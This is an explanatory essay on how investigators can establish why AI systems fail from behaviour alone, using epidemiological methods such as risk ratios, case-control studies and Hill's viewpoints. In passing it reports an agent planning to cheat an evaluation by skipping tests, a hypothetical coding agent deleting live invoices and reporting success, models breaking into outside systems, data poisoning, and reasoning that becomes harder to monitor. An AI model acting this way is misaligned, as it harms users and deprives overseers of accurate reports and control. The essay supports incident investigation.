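# Finding out why AI systems fail from their behaviour alone

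## What does it mean to find a cause without seeing inside the system?

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of an AI system caused harm, or could have. For example, a chatbot might give one customer's records to another, or a program that writes software might delete a company's data. Investigators then have to find out why it happened, to settle who is responsible and to prevent it from happening again. They usually have plenty of behavioural data, which is everything an observer can record without looking inside the system: its inputs, its outputs, the commands it issued and their effects. They seldom have a usable account of the computation that led from the inputs to the outputs. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have often been in the same position, and they identified many causes long before anyone could describe how those causes worked in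 the body. Whether their methods can also identify the causes of AI failures depends first on what counts as a cause and on what investigators can get access to.

### The system and its records

Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts it after each error. If the model completes "to be or not to" with "the", the adjustment makes it less likely to do so again. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for example by having people rate its answers, so that it refuses harmful requests and works through problems step by step.

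Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights while it processes a particular text. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a bank account, that let it act as well as write. Software called scaffolding assembles the text that the model receives, passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the scaffolding can be at fault too. For example, an agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass some of the error messages to the model.

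The transcript of a run records the instructions, the model's outputs, its tool calls and the tools' replies, in order. It often includes written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text that the model produces before it acts. This text sometimes explains the action. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its tests. But they also warn that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the action. It may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An investigator therefore has to treat written reasoning as part of the behaviour to be explained.

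### Who can see what

Most investigators cannot study a model's internals because they do not have them. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access adds deployment records, such as logs, prompts, tool calls and the documents the system could look up. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Auditors use "grey-box" differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), it means a partial view of the internals. The forensic definition is more helpful for incidents, because the company that first notices a failure usually has the deployment records.

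Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one imaginary case through all three levels. An AI assistant at a financial advice firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier, which has white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports high confidence. The firm works from its logs and re-runs of the parts it controls. It finds that a suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and reports medium confidence. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or the input. By then, the supplier has updated the model.

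These grades of confidence are judgements about a hypothetical case, not measurements. In this case, the regulator can't see the model's internals, but it also lacks the training data and the original version of the model, and has only the logs that the firm hands over. With the training data, the original model and the full logs, it could do much more, even without access to the internals.

Developers have access to their models' internals but cannot yet interpret most of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed, and rightly so, to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work. Researchers have made progress since then, but they disagree about how much. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, and now gives priority to narrower work meant to improve safety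 sooner. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata offers a more hopeful working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units of computation inside a model, even in models with trillions of weights. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to handle each token, but a larger number of them, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. Both could be right. Even if every neuron had one plain job, an investigator would still have to show how a great many of them combined to produce one bad command, perhaps hours into a run.

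### Causes and mechanisms

For the purpose of prevention, a cause is something whose change would change the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, this idea is popular with scientists and statisticians, and it separates causes from signs. A barometer falls before a storm because both follow from a drop in air pressure, but nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle. To test a suspected cause, the change must be an intervention, which in the technical sense is a change to that cause that can affect the outcome only through it. Giving patients a pill to test a drug may not meet this condition, because the experience of treatment may help them recover even if the drug does nothing.

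Language models often choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Changing the outcome therefore has to mean changing how often it occurs.

It is possible to know a cause without knowing its mechanism, the parts and steps by which it produces its effect. Someone who flips a switch ten times and sees the lamp respond every time knows that the switch controls the lamp, even if they know nothing about wiring. CSET gives an example from AI. Users of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, noticed that it refused to criticise China's ruling party. When people downloaded the weights and ran them independently, the refusals disappeared, so by CSET's account the cause was in the software around the model. Nobody had to read the weights to learn this, only to run them without that software. This is difference-making evidence,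 which shows that the outcome changes when the suspected cause changes.

Such tests are far easier to run on AI systems than on most things that go wrong. An auditor checking a firm's human recruiters for discrimination has trouble giving them the same case over and over. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an AI system is easy to query repeatedly. This advantage lasts only while the version that failed is still available, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a supplier may silently update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation.

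The definition has a known weakness when something else would have produced the same outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), the philosopher David Lewis gave the definition its best-known form in 1973: if the one event had not occurred, the other would not have occurred either. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental morphine overdose. The overdose caused the death, but the disease would have killed the patient anyway. The same can happen in an agent's run. If an investigator removes the instruction that triggered a deletion, something else in the prompt may trigger it two steps later. It helps to describe the outcome more precisely, for example as a death on Monday when the disease would have killed the patient on Tuesday. An investigator who records only whether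 the harm occurred can miss a real cause.

### Four answers to "why did it fail?"

Suppose a small company has a coding agent update its billing software. The manager's prompt ends with "this has to be live by five o'clock". Halfway through, the update stops with an error because some old invoices do not fit the new format. The agent deletes the old invoices from the live database, which was last backed up eleven days ago. The update then goes through, and the agent reports success.

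To find out why the agent deleted the invoices, an engineer re-runs the job without the last sentence of the prompt, which gave the deadline. The agent now nearly always stops and reports the error, so the deadline was the trigger, the feature of the situation that set off the failure. A tester then tries the same model on other jobs and finds that, under pressure to finish, it tends to remove whatever blocks the task. This standing tendency to fail in a certain kind of situation is a disposition.

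The model's developer reviews the training and finds a long series of exercises in throwaway databases, where automatic tests rewarded finished work and deletion had no consequences. A version trained without those exercises leaves the invoices alone. The exercises are the training origin, the part of training that gave the model its disposition. The company had also let the agent delete live records without approval and had neglected its backups, which was an organisational failure.

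All four answers are true. They name different points in the same chain of events, and a change at any one of them would have saved the invoices. The changes differ in how much they protect. Rewording the prompt protects one job, while retraining the model protects every customer who uses it. Withdrawing the permission to delete helps only this company, but it also guards against failures that nobody there has thought of yet.

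Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction between system factors, which "predispose" an agent to incidents, and contextual factors, which "precipitate" them. Their system factors include training, scaffolding and standing instructions. It helps to separate a disposition from its origin in training, because a developer can measure the disposition by testing the finished model but may not find its origin. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users. The disposition was clear, but OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused it.

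Technical investigations most easily leave out organisational causes. Aviation investigators use a classification that runs from the unsafe act, through the conditions and supervision behind it, to the processes of the whole organisation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, treats aviation as the gold standard. It objects to explanations that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated", because the cause could be a poisoned dataset, a hostile prompt or a badly written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and each needs a different remedy.

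Many organisational causes are absences, such as a missing approval step, and philosophers disagree about whether an absence can cause anything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byron promises to water a neighbour's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. It sounds natural to say that Byron's neglect killed the plant, but odd to say the same of Chris, another neighbour, who promised nothing but could also have saved it by watering it. Calling a missing safeguard a cause therefore partly involves judging who should have supplied it, and re-running the system cannot settle that. Singling out one condition as *the* cause raises the same difficulty. Scientists from a planet without oxygen might well attribute a house fire to the oxygen.

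Real incidents also get more than one explanation. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic spoke of both a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned", according to TechSpot. When Anthropic searched one model's training for the source of its biased reasoning, it found no single root cause.

### One failure, or failures in general

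"The deadline caused this deletion" is a claim about a particular event, while "deadlines cause deletions" is about a kind of event. Philosophers call these token causation and type causation, and either claim can be true without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a golfer whose ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. A general claim can also be true when it has no actual instances, as with the claim that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, which nobody has ever died from doing.

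The same holds for agents. The five o'clock deadline may have caused this agent to delete the invoices even if deadlines make no difference on average, or make agents more careful. Conversely, deadlines may raise the failure rate in general even though this agent, in this run, would have deleted the invoices anyway. To test the single case, an investigator re-runs that transcript with the deadline removed. Testing the general claim requires comparing many runs, over many prompts, with and without a deadline.

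Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 runs of a coding agent. Reviewers have marked every run in which the agent took a destructive action, such as deleting files it wasn't told to touch. They have also marked every run whose prompt stressed a deadline.

| Prompt | Runs with a destructive action | Runs without one | All runs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed a deadline | 62 | 1,938 | 2,000 | 3.1% |
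| Did not | 86 | 7,914 | 8,000 | 1.1% |

In epidemiological terms, the deadline is the exposure, or suspected cause. The risk is the share of runs in a group that fail, which is 62 / 2,000, or 3.1%, with a deadline and 86 / 8,000, or 1.075%, without one. The risk difference is the first risk minus the second, which is about 2 percentage points, or 20 more failures per 1,000 runs. The risk ratio is the first risk divided by the second, which is about 2.9.

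The ratio measures how strongly the exposure and the failure are associated, and the difference measures how much harm is at stake. If both risks were a thousand times smaller, the ratio would still be 2.9, but the company would see roughly one extra failure per 50,000 deadline runs.

At the lower rate, the 2,000 deadline runs would have produced 21 or 22 failures. They produced 62, about 40 more. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 2.1 to 4.0, well above the 1.0 that would mean no association. Even if the deadline caused all of the extra failures, we could not tell from the table which of the 62 they were, so here too the general claim would not establish the cause of any particular failure.

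The harder problem is confounding, a misleading association that arises because a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, as air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm. People chose when to mention a deadline rather than doing so at random, and their reasons may be related to the risk. Perhaps they stress a deadline when the task is difficult, or when a service is already down and the agent has wider permissions than usual. Confounding can also hide an effect. If people mention deadlines mostly for small routine chores, the real effect of a deadline is larger than 2.9.

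The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this difference. P(failure | deadline) is the probability of failure in runs where the prompt happened to include a deadline, and P(failure | do(deadline)) is the probability of failure if we added a deadline to every prompt and changed nothing else. The table gives only the first, so we can't tell from it whether the deadline caused the 40 extra failures or people tended to include deadlines in jobs that were already more likely to fail.

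## Can a cause be established before its mechanism is known?

Epidemiologists often have only evidence like the deadline table, because they cannot decide who drinks dirty water or who smokes. Even so, people who argue that a cause can be found before its mechanism usually cite two epidemiological investigations, one into cholera in 1854 and one into lung cancer in 1950. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes measuring AI risks by similar methods, does the same. In both investigations, most of the work was ruling out other explanations for an association.

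### Two water companies

When cholera returned to London in 1854, most doctors thought it spread through foul air. John Snow, a London doctor, thought people caught it by swallowing something from the excrement of earlier patients. He found a way to test this south of the Thames. Two water companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company, had once competed for customers there and had laid pipes down the same streets, so neighbours often had different suppliers. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still took its water from the river at Battersea. Both companies supplied rich and poor, and most residents had not chosen their supplier.

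Snow got the addresses of people who had died and tried to find out which company supplied each house. Many tenants didn't know, because their landlords paid the bill, so he tested the water with silver nitrate, which reacts with salt. The Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained about forty times as much salt as the Lambeth's. For the first seven weeks of the epidemic, he put the deaths at 1,263 in the Southwark and Vauxhall's 40,046 houses, or 315 per 10,000, and at 98 in the Lambeth's 26,107 houses, or about 37 per 10,000.

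The first rate is about 8.4 times the second, but the ratio fell during the epidemic, from 14 in the first four weeks to about 5 in the seven weeks after Snow finished his own inquiry, when local registrars collected the data. Snow reasonably explained that cholera also spread in other ways, so a larger epidemic gave Lambeth customers more chances to catch it without drinking sewage at home. A risk ratio depends on how often the outcome happens without the exposure, so the same cause can have a different ratio somewhere else.

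Snow's figures of 315 and 37 are weaker evidence than the story of the shared streets suggests, because he did not know how many houses each company supplied in those streets and had to divide by all of its customers. Those customers included people in twelve sub-districts that had only Southwark and Vauxhall water, who may have differed from Lambeth customers in other ways. Another of Snow's comparisons partly deals with this problem. In the epidemic of 1849, before the Lambeth Company moved its intake, both companies supplied dirty water. Between 1849 and 1854, cholera deaths rose by 9% in the sub-districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall served (from 2,261 to 2,458) and fell by 35% in those that the companies shared (from 3,905 to 2,547). Features of the districts that stayed the same between the two epidemics, such as low ground, cannot explain why deaths rose in one group and fell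 in the other.

Low ground was a serious rival to dirty water as an explanation for cholera. William Farr, the government's statistician, had found that cholera killed more people in the lower parts of London, which fitted the theory that foul air caused the disease. Snow replied that some of the highest towns in the country had suffered badly, and that several large buildings on low ground in London, with deep wells of their own, had nearly escaped cholera. He thought low districts had more cholera because their water was dirtier, which explained both Farr's finding and the exceptions.

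### Two non-smokers

Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Suspected causes included car exhaust, dust from tarred roads and tobacco. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared people with the disease to people without it, a design called a case-control study. Their interviewers asked 709 lung cancer patients in twenty London hospitals about their smoking. For each patient, they also questioned a control, a person without cancer who was of the same sex and similar age and usually in the same hospital. The figures for men were as follows.

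| | Smokers | Non-smokers | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Controls | 622 | 27 | 649 |

The deadline table gave the risk of a destructive action, but this table can't give the risk of lung cancer, since half of these men had the disease only because the researchers chose to interview equal numbers of patients and controls. It can still give an odds ratio. The odds that a patient was a smoker were 647 to 2, or 323.5, and the odds that a control was a smoker were 622 to 27, or about 23.

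Odds ratio = (647 / 2) ÷ (622 / 27) = (647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14.0

Comparing smokers' odds of having the disease with non-smokers' odds gives the same ratio. When a disease is rare, the odds of having it are almost equal to the risk, so smokers had roughly 14 times the risk of non-smokers, provided the controls smoked about as much as men in general. The estimate is imprecise because only two of the male patients were non-smokers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 59, and one more non-smoker among the patients would have lowered the ratio to about 9. Chance still cannot plausibly account for the difference, and smoking was also associated with the disease in women, with an odds ratio of about 2.5.

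Bias was a bigger worry, because the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer and might have pressed them harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill checked this by looking at 209 other patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers' beliefs had inflated the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but they had smoked no more than the other patients without the disease. The risk also seemed to rise with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill tentatively estimated it at 6 times that of non-smokers for people who smoked about 3 cigarettes a day, 26 times at 20 and 49 times at 35. Lung cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the smoking always came first, and they could think of no common cause that would make someone smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later.

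Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer, though they had no evidence about which substance was responsible. Patients who inhaled the smoke seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, which counted against the obvious mechanism. The only known carcinogen found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticides sprayed on the crop. If so, unsprayed tobacco might have been safe. Doll and Hill therefore knew enough to advise people not to smoke, without knowing whether anyone could make a safe cigarette.

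### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill's *The Environment and Disease* (1965) lists nine things to consider before calling an association causal, in the sense that matters for prevention. They have become known as criteria, but Hill called them viewpoints and said that none was indispensable and none could settle the matter alone. Some apply to AI systems much better than others.

| Viewpoint | What Hill looked for | Use for AI systems |
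|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large ratio between exposed and unexposed groups | Good |
| Consistency | The same result in different places and by different methods | Good across different models, poor for repeated runs of one |
| Specificity | An exposure linked to one kind of harm and not to others | Poor |
| Temporality | The exposure came before the harm | Good, since logs record the order of events |
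| Biological gradient | More exposure goes with more harm | Good if the investigator sets the dose |
| Plausibility | A believable mechanism | Poor |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with what is known about the disease | Limited |
| Experiment | The harm becomes rarer when someone removes the exposure | Very good |
| Analogy | A similar exposure is already known to do similar harm | Poor |

Hill put strength first because a confounder that could produce a very large ratio ought to be hard to miss. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues had already given this idea a mathematical form in 1959. Suppose that deadlines have no effect on a coding agent, and that deadline runs fail more often only because they involve more difficult tasks. Let p₁ be the share of difficult tasks among the deadline runs and p₀ their share among the others. Let r be the risk of failure on a difficult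 task and s the lower risk on an easy one. Then

risk ratio = [p₁r + (1 − p₁)s] / [p₀r + (1 − p₀)s] ≤ p₁ / p₀

The two sides are equal only when easy tasks never fail. The ratio in the deadline table was 2.9, so to explain it, difficult tasks would have to be at least 2.9 times as common in the deadline runs as in the other runs. If 30% of the other runs involved a difficult task, about 87% of the deadline runs would have to. That could be true, and a reviewer could check it by reading a sample of the prompts. For smoking, later and larger studies gave ratios of nine or ten, and nobody found a trait that was nine times as common in smokers and could explain the cancer.

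Consistency is easy to overrate for AI systems. Hill preferred agreement between different methods to exact repetition, because a repeated study can repeat its mistakes. A thousand runs of one model, like a thousand measurements of one patient, may show very precisely how that model behaves but nothing about other models. Even agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it seems if the companies trained them on much the same text.

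Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, compared the nine viewpoints with newer methods and were wary of two that look convincing. They point out that confounding can easily produce a gradient. If people set tighter deadlines for more difficult tasks, failures will rise with urgency even if urgency does nothing. An investigator who can re-run the agent avoids this problem by changing only the deadline on the same task. They add that specificity is rare, and suggest looking instead at outcomes that the exposure could not have affected. If runs with deadlines also suffer more network failures, which a sentence in a prompt cannot cause, those runs must differ from the others in some other way. Doll and Hill's check on their interviewers used similar reasoning.

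Plausibility needs the most caution. Hill was convinced that nobody could demand it, because it depends on what people know at the time. A nineteenth-century prize essay on statistics called it absurd for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on vermin, but lice do carry it. People know so little about how language models work that they tend to rely on what they know about each other. For example, it sounds plausible that a deadline made an agent delete some invoices, because deadlines make people careless. But that is evidence about people, so an investigator should give it little weight. Arguments by analogy between people and models have the same fault.

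AI investigators have an advantage over Hill because they can often run experiments deliberately. Hill thought that experiment could provide the strongest support for a causal claim, but he could appeal to it only occasionally, when someone had cleaned up a factory or stopped smoking and he could see what followed. His most striking case was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer and eleven of nasal sinus cancer. At national rates, he would have expected one death from lung cancer and a fraction of a death from nasal cancer. The refinery had changed some of its processes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who started work after that year developed nasal cancer. The change had apparently removed the cause, although nobody had identified the substance responsible.

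### How each kind of evidence has misled

Researchers have also drawn confident but wrong conclusions from observational studies. Through the 1980s and 1990s, they found that women who took hormones after the menopause had roughly 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease than women who did not, which suggested that hormones protected the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combination of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. By then 164 of the 8,506 women on hormones had suffered a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 122 of the 8,102 on placebo. The hormones had raised the rate of these events by an estimated 29% (hazard ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

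One reason the observational studies disagreed with the trial is that women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. Another is that many of them had been taking hormones for years when the studies began, so women whom the treatment had harmed early on were missing from the comparison. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the largest observational studies as if it had been a trial, following each woman from when she started treatment. Once they also accounted for time since menopause and length of follow-up, most of the disagreement with the trial disappeared. The original analysis had made the data look worse than they were, and researchers went back to check it only because of the trial.

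In two trials, lung cancer was more common among people given beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables, although observation and a plausible mechanism had both suggested that it would be less common. People who ate more beta-carotene, or had more of it in their blood, got less lung cancer. Beta-carotene is also an antioxidant, and researchers had reason to think that antioxidants protect cells from the damage that leads to cancer. But in a Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers, reported in 1994, doctors found 474 lung cancers among the half who took beta-carotene and 402 among the half who did not, an increase of about 18%. An American trial gave it together with vitamin A to people at high risk, mostly smokers and former smokers. Lung cancer was 28% more common in the treated group, and the researchers stopped the trial early in 1996.

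The best-known failure of reasoning from mechanism concerns irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these beats, so doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives and prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning under favourable conditions, randomising only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths were from disturbances of heart rhythm, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

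The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as doctors could see, but had also more than doubled the death rate. Doctors knew one step of the mechanism and assumed that the drugs did nothing else that mattered. They had treated a sign of risk without reducing the risk itself, and developers can make the same mistake when they train an AI system to score well on a stand-in for good behaviour. Someone who knew nothing about the heart could have learned the right answer from CAST, which compared only how many patients died.

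### Does a cause need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that neither kind of evidence is normally enough alone. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019) restates the thesis and the case for it, roughly as follows.

1. When researchers observe a correlation between A and B, causation is only one of many possible explanations. Williamson lists thirteen, including chance, confounding, reverse causation and an overlap in the meaning of the two variables.
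2. Good studies can establish that the correlation is genuine and that known confounders do not account for it. They may still miss a confounder that nobody had reason to suspect.
3. If A does cause B, then some mechanism leads from A to B and accounts for the correlation.
4. Therefore anyone who wants to establish that A causes B normally has to establish both the correlation and the existence of such a mechanism.

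The thesis requires researchers to show only that a mechanism exists, not to know its details. The word "normally" allows for exceptions involving absences, such as a missing approval step, where there may be no chain of parts and events from cause to effect. Williamson counts a claim as established only if it is secure enough to serve as evidence for other claims. People may sensibly act on much less than that when a precaution imposes little burden or delay is dangerous.

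The last step is open to question. If every cause has a mechanism, then establishing a cause by any method also shows that a mechanism exists, and the extra requirement may add nothing. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argued that researchers with high-quality controlled studies do not need to reason from mechanisms. His examples include aspirin for pain and general anaesthesia, which doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. Williamson grants that clinical studies can be enough, but says that this fits the thesis. If many good trials agree on a large effect, and researchers have ruled out bias, chance and other explanations, then some mechanism must connect treatment and outcome, so the trials have supplied both kinds of evidence. He adds that studies seldom meet these conditions in practice.

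Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, had already identified the ambiguity behind much of this argument. "Evidence of a mechanism" can mean a particular type of evidence, such as laboratory work, or any evidence that a mechanism exists, which can include a clinical trial. She also separated which mechanism we want evidence of from how much evidence we need, and concluded that only two weaker versions of the thesis are worth defending. Alex Broadbent, also in 2011, objected to a strong version. He argued that it is bad method to make causal inference depend on identifying the mechanism, but Russo and Williamson require less than that.

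Even a weak requirement for evidence about mechanisms can change a verdict about a cause. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek randomised trial in which people prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The group that received the prayers had had shorter stays. Nobody should believe that the prayers worked, because we know of no mechanism that could affect the past. Evidence about mechanisms can also make up for limited evidence in humans. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had only limited human evidence that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. Williamson recounts that when the agency looked again some years later, it had little new human evidence but much more about how the acid caused cancer, and it judged the case strong enough. The agency also found a correlation between the heaviest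 mobile phone use and certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak and it left the question open.

### Smoking and Semmelweis as tests

The history of smoking gives the thesis some support. When Hill wrote in 1965, researchers had observed changes in the lining of smokers' airways and had isolated substances from smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. This evidence helped answer the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Such genes could not explain why substances from smoke gave animals cancer. But Hill thought that a lack of laboratory evidence could not have invalidated what epidemiologists had observed in people. He said much the same about Snow's work on cholera. Robert Koch identified the bacterium about thirty years after that work, and Hill thought the delay made Snow's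 case harder to defend but did not really weaken it.

Part of each causal path was known even before that. Smoke plainly reached the lungs, and Snow could trace the route from patients to sewers to the river to the kitchen tap. Both men knew that a path existed but not the details of what happened at the end of it, which is all the weaker version of the thesis requires.

Ignaz Semmelweis's work at Vienna's general hospital in the 1840s is a harder test. Doctors and medical students staffed one maternity clinic there, and midwives staffed the other. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 of 20,042 mothers (9.9%) died in the doctors' clinic, against 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) in the midwives' clinic. Which clinic a woman went to depended largely on the day she arrived, so the two groups should have been similar. The weather was the same for both, and the midwives' clinic was if anything more crowded. In 1847 a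 colleague died after a knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same signs as the mothers'. Semmelweis realised that doctors and students, unlike midwives, came to the clinic from dissecting corpses, and concluded that they carried some poisonous matter on their hands. He made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rate was 1.3% in both clinics.

By Hill's standards this was excellent evidence, with a strong association, a comparison close to random, and an experiment that removed the difference. Many leading doctors still rejected it, and it won general acceptance only after germ theory explained it. Defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis take this as a sign that doctors do demand a mechanism, though it may also have mattered that Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861. Even if the thesis describes how doctors behaved, they behaved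 badly, because washing hands was easy and mothers were dying. Semmelweis had proposed a mechanism that was roughly right, but it did not fit what his colleagues already believed about disease, and people who demand a mechanism can easily end up demanding a familiar one.

For language models the weak requirement is unusually easy to meet. A model computes each output from the text in front of it, so a path exists from every sentence in the prompt to every later action. An investigator still needs difference-making evidence to show that a particular sentence had any effect. An investigator can sometimes tell from the logs that there was no path, which is also the reason for ignoring the prayer trial. For example, if a file contains a malicious instruction but neither the agent nor its scaffolding ever read the file, the instruction cannot have affected the run, however often such files turn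 up in failed runs.

### The dispute over the black box

By the 1990s epidemiologists were arguing about whether they relied too much on studies that related exposures to diseases without examining what connected them. Critics called this "black box" epidemiology. Petr Skrabanek argued in 1994 that it produced endless associations that explained nothing and often contradicted each other. David Savitz defended it the same year because it had given people useful ways to prevent disease. Both had a point, since the method that linked smoking to lung cancer also led to the mistakes about hormones and beta-carotene.

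In 1996 Mervyn and Ezra Susser criticised black-box studies for a different reason. They thought these studies had served well against chronic diseases but had narrowed attention to risk factors in individuals, overlooking both the molecular processes inside the body and the social conditions that exposed people to the risks. They wanted epidemiologists to think in terms of nested boxes, from molecules to whole societies. An AI incident has similar levels. The company that lost its invoices could have studied every activation in the model without learning that nobody had checked the backups.

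In 2025 Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made a more practical case for mechanisms. He still accepts that a randomised experiment can measure an effect without any account of how it comes about, but he has come to think that an effect is rarely useful without a model of its mechanism. Most effects are small, so data alone are seldom enough to estimate them precisely. People nearly always want to apply the result to another group, and they need to know how the effect varies within that group. Even when a black-box experiment reveals a clear effect, researchers will want to understand it before they go further. Gelman allows one exception, for screening, where researchers test many possible causes to find the few that deserve closer study.

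The first of these reasons is less of a problem for AI systems, because an investigator can repeat a run thousands of times and measure even a small effect precisely. The others apply fully. An engineer who finds by experiment that a deadline made one agent delete invoices still doesn't know what next month's model will do with someone's medical records.

Knowing the mechanism would help in applying a result to a new setting, but only to a limited extent. Howick and Aronson list four difficulties. Our understanding of mechanisms is usually incomplete, they may work differently outside the laboratory, and they can have paradoxical effects, as the heart drugs did. The fourth is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To rely on a mechanism in a new population, researchers must know that it works the same way there, but if they knew that much about the population,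 they might not need to extrapolate. Testers of an AI system can often avoid this problem by running the new model on the new task and counting the failures. This costs far less than another clinical trial, but it covers only the situations that somebody thinks to test.

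## What can incident reports show about why AI systems fail?

Incident reports describe situations that no tester thought to try, which is one reason drug regulators keep collecting reports for years after a medicine's trials end. But a report describes a failure without the many times the same system worked. It also usually leaves out most of the information an investigator would need to find the cause.

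### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and public submissions about AI failures, and groups those about the same event as one incident. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor based on news articles. Both help people learn what kinds of failure have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

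Counting incidents requires a case definition, a rule for deciding which events to count. Incident databases use different definitions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission check stops it, only the AI Incident Database would count it as an incident. A definition must also specify how to count repeats. If one faulty model deletes files at 500 companies, that could be one incident or 500, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

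The AI Incident Database also assigns a technical cause to some incidents, but news stories rarely contain enough information to support one. Ezell and colleagues mention a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which reviewers attributed to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that its training data were skewed. Nobody could tell from the public record whether, for example, the people who rated its answers had received bad instructions. Two self-driving car crashes can also get the same label even if one car failed to notice sudden braking and the other misread a stop sign.

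### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, it causes harm once in every 100,000 uses, and 5% of the victims report it. That makes 100 harms and 5 reports. The next year people use it 40 million times, an update halves the risk per use, and press coverage raises the share of victims who report to 10%. There are now 200 harms and 20 reports, so reports have quadrupled even though the risk per use has halved.

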